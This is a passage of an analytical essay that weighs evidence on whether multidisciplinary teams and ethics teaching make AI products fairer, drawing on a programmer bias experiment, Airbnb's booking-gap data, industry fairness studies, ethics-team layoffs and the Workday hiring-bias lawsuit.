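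"Participation as consultation" means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. Sloane and colleagues include workshops and design sprints, so their objection applies to Pham's discovery sprint. Families could spend hours explaining their internet problems to a software company and never learn whether their answers changed anything. The company may then introduce the product in places where nobody has consulted the residents, because companies want to reach new markets without paying for new consultations.

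The critics want "participation as justice", a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes this as communities helping to decide "if and how a model should be built", which comes close to giving them standing. Pham moves towards this when she recommends putting community members on teams. Sloane and colleagues would also pay them for the work and budget for continuing the partnership as the product spreads. They doubt that a profit-seeking company can do this properly, and call design justice in that setting almost an oxymoron.

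Scholars who might join such teams disagree about this too. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) proposes approaching the large questions about AI through the humanities' close study of particular texts, communities and objects. Hemment and Kommers, in *Why the Humanities must shape the future of AI*, want artists, sociologists, historians and poets to help design the technology itself. In the University of Edinburgh's version of their article, they attribute the uniformity of social media to companies' business models as well as to "who was in the room", an explanation consistent with both Pham's argument and Green's.

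In slides for a talk, the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the language model paper with Gebru and Mitchell, urges humanities scholars to "resist hierarchies of knowledge" (Bender, 2026), which Pham has wanted since 2018. But Bender also urges them to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and scholarship. Scholars who refuse can't lend a company their reputation, though they also give up the chance to question the next database field before an engineer writes it into code.

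## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Pham expects a team with more disciplines to build a better product, while her critics expect managers to overrule the people from the added disciplines. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, though seldom with the kind of team she recommends. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about how people experience their work, which can't show how a product would have turned out without those people.

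### Do mixed teams build different products?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers for *Biased Programmers?* (2020). Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

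The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received biased training data, drawn from an unrepresentative sample of people, and the second received data from a representative sample. The third received the biased data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

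Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about them in particular. But it counts against the idea that having a more diverse group of programmers is enough to remove bias.

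Mixed teams could still have an advantage in accuracy. Two men tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. If one program overestimates an applicant's score by 10 points and another overestimates it by 6, their average is 8 points too high. If the second program instead underestimates the score by 6, the average is only 2 points too high. But averaging won't remove an error that both programs learned from the same data.

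The experiment is a weak test of Pham's main proposal. Everyone in it was an engineer, working on a problem and a dataset that someone else had chosen. A sociologist on a real team might have asked who was missing from the data, or whether an employer should be predicting mathematics scores at all. If data is the main source of bias, those are good questions to ask early, so the result is compatible with Pham's argument but doesn't confirm it.

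*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports on teams in general. Job-related diversity, which includes differences in members' job function and length of service, had a positive average correlation with performance of less than 0.1, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well teams performed.

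The average may combine larger positive and negative effects. Wallrich and colleagues explain that people with different backgrounds bring more ideas to a team, but they may also split into camps and communicate badly, a problem similar to the language gap Pham describes. Across the types of diversity they studied, the link with performance was more positive when the work was complex or creative, as much software design is. It was also more positive in settings with less "power distance", where people are less willing to accept unequal authority. This last finding is only a correlation, but it fits the critics' view that expertise helps most when nobody can simply overrule it.

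These studies typically judge a team's performance by its productivity, creativity or financial results. Those are also the wrong measures for part of the dispute, because a team could do well on all three while building something that harms people who never use it.

Early discussion can affect which products a team pursues. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) reports that when practitioners compared several ideas for AI products at once, ethical risks often took precedence in their discussions, and they rejected some ideas mainly for ethical reasons. This supports Pham's advice to raise ethical questions before building begins.

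Pham praised Airbnb for centring the work of Laura Murphy, a civil rights expert who began advising the company in 2016. Airbnb measures how often guests who click "Reserve" end up with a confirmed booking, and compares this rate by the race that others would probably perceive the guests to be. For 2021, it took a random sample of 750,000 requests and judged race from first names and profile photos, according to Fortune (2022). The first three rows below come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), and the last two follow from them.

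| US guests | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Successful bookings, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failed bookings, guests perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Failed bookings, guests perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Between 2021 and 2023, the percentage-point gap in booking failure rates between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white almost halved, partly because bookings failed less often for everyone. Guests perceived as Black were about 46% more likely to have a booking fail in 2021, and still about 37% more likely in 2023.

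Some of the changes show how a neutral rule can have unequal effects. Airbnb found in 2022 that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests with reviews find it easier to book. The company then made it easier for guests to receive a review when a companion had made the booking. An engineer could easily overlook this problem, but Pham would expect a civil rights expert to look for it.

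The figures don't show how much Murphy or the anti-discrimination team contributed. Airbnb credits its changes only "in part", and some of them, such as making pending requests more prominent to hosts, could help any guest. Airbnb didn't compare guests who got the changes with similar guests who didn't. Murphy also credits commitment from the company's leaders, so the case gives some support to both Pham and her critics.

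### Do non-engineers get standing?

For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues studied how people from different disciplines work together on AI fairness. Their 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers, product managers and subject experts. The researchers interviewed 17 of them and held five workshops.

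Much of their work was translating between disciplines. One data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through healthcare examples. A product manager turned some regular team meetings into sessions where engineers and user-facing staff compared how they judged fairness. These examples support Pham's view that people from different disciplines need help to understand each other. But most employers didn't count this work in annual reviews, and one engineer used her spare time to write training material that her company later gave to all new employees.

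Another data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly rejected it. A bias against non-engineers doesn't explain the rejections, because this data scientist, like Gebru, was a technical employee. A colleague then suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment that every team had to complete before launching a product. This worked because the privacy process already had authority, so nobody had to be persuaded to answer the questions. But requiring teams to answer a question doesn't give anyone the right to reject a bad answer.

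People also changed their arguments to suit the engineers. A product manager began scoring fairness work from 1 to 10, explaining, "Engineers, they just don't like low scores." Other participants also used numbers but worried that the numbers left out much of what fairness means. An anthropologist who can influence a team only by turning her findings into a score has some influence, but she still has to work on the engineers' terms.

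All of the participants had already worked on fairness, and most worked for large companies, so their experience may not be typical. Those who used privacy procedures all came from companies with at least 25,000 employees, and a small company may have no such procedures. Deng and colleagues also didn't compare products, so they can't say whether the checklist made any product fairer.

A later review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers far more people, drawing on 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on matters such as fairness, transparency and safety. In the early studies, this work mostly depended on individuals who cared about it, and companies tested for bias after a public embarrassment. Studies since 2023 describe changes Pham has wanted for years. The work now has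 specialist jobs and regular procedures, some teams consider bias while they are still defining the problem, and user researchers increasingly take part in fairness testing.

However, support for the people doing the work remains uneven. In regulated fields such as finance and personnel, the review describes companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. The evidence also has a common weakness, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed.

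Two more recent studies suggest why formal procedures may not be enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that staff resistance was a more pressing problem. It drew on only five formal interviews, along with observed meetings and informal conversations. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several practitioners described "ethical fatigue", the strain of trying to uphold moral commitments in workplaces that value fast delivery more. A responsible technology champion could face both resistance from colleagues and this fatigue.

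Having a whole team doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's principles, but kept the central office that set policy. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, its co-leader, resigned and said safety had taken second place to products.

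These closures support one of the critics' claims, that executives can remove a source of objections whenever they like. They don't show that the teams were useless, and a company may move specialists into product groups for good reasons.

### Does ethics teaching change later work?

Attitudes in the industry have changed since Pham began arguing for different computing degrees. A review by Deng and colleagues cites a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second interviews, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But the review also links awareness to company policies, public debate and laws such as Europe's data protection regulation. An engineer may have learned to care about privacy from an employer's lawyers, so the effect of a university course is hard to isolate.

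People who care about a problem may still lack the skill or time to deal with it. Many of the studies in the review suggest that awareness has grown faster than training, and that practitioners who accept these values in principle don't always prioritize them in daily work.

Evaluations of ethics modules usually ask students about their interest and confidence. The answers can show that a module affected attitudes, but a student who leaves the class determined to raise objections may say nothing in her first job. A better test would compare graduates from before and after their university introduced the modules, and look at what they built or whom they consulted. It would also have to account for whether their employers reward or punish people who raise objections.

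The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues comes closer to measuring conduct, because two of its groups received a small amount of instruction before writing their programs. One group received a reminder about bias, and the other received the reminder and a technical paper. The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less erratic, but did little to reduce the tendency to err in one direction. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and as a group they wrote worse programs than the engineers who had only the reminder.

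A short paper is very different from a degree course, and the engineers had no teacher. Still, the result gives universities a reason to put ethics into technical assignments, where students can practise a method until they can use it. It doesn't show whether teaching achieves Pham's other aim, that engineers recognise when they need to talk to someone else.

### Salesforce and Workday

Pham's praise for Salesforce and Workday needs outside support because she had ties to both companies, which she disclosed. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018, and Pham was on its first advisory board. She describes it as a place where employees, executives and outside experts guide decisions, and says it was ready when interest in AI surged. She explains how the office was meant to work but doesn't name a product it changed or a sale it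 stopped.

While working at Workday, Pham praised its Responsible AI team for convening boards from several disciplines. The company is now defending a lawsuit over its hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday's tools. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections in the case allegedly arrived within hours. The plaintiffs allege, and Workday denies, that the company trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce those employers' biases.

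The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates. It rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court has also distinguished what Workday's own AI does from the criteria that employers choose. The applicants can sue Workday as the employers' agent only over the AI.

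In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the bar at this first stage is low and that courts examine the evidence more closely later. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that it tests its products "as part of our Responsible AI program" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Workday therefore now uses the programme Pham praised as part of its public defence.

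The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger groups. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

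Even a final verdict couldn't settle whether boards like Workday's are effective. If the company loses, the board may have missed the problem, or managers may have ignored its warning. Some of the disputed features came from HiredScore, a hiring software company that Workday bought in 2024, so the board may have had no say in their original design. If Workday wins, it may be because the applicants can't prove that the AI scored them, or because the employers were responsible.

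The board's records would be more useful, since they could show what its members objected to and what Workday did about it. Figures like Airbnb's would also be more useful, showing how the software rates equally qualified applicants of different ages and races before and after a change the board requested.
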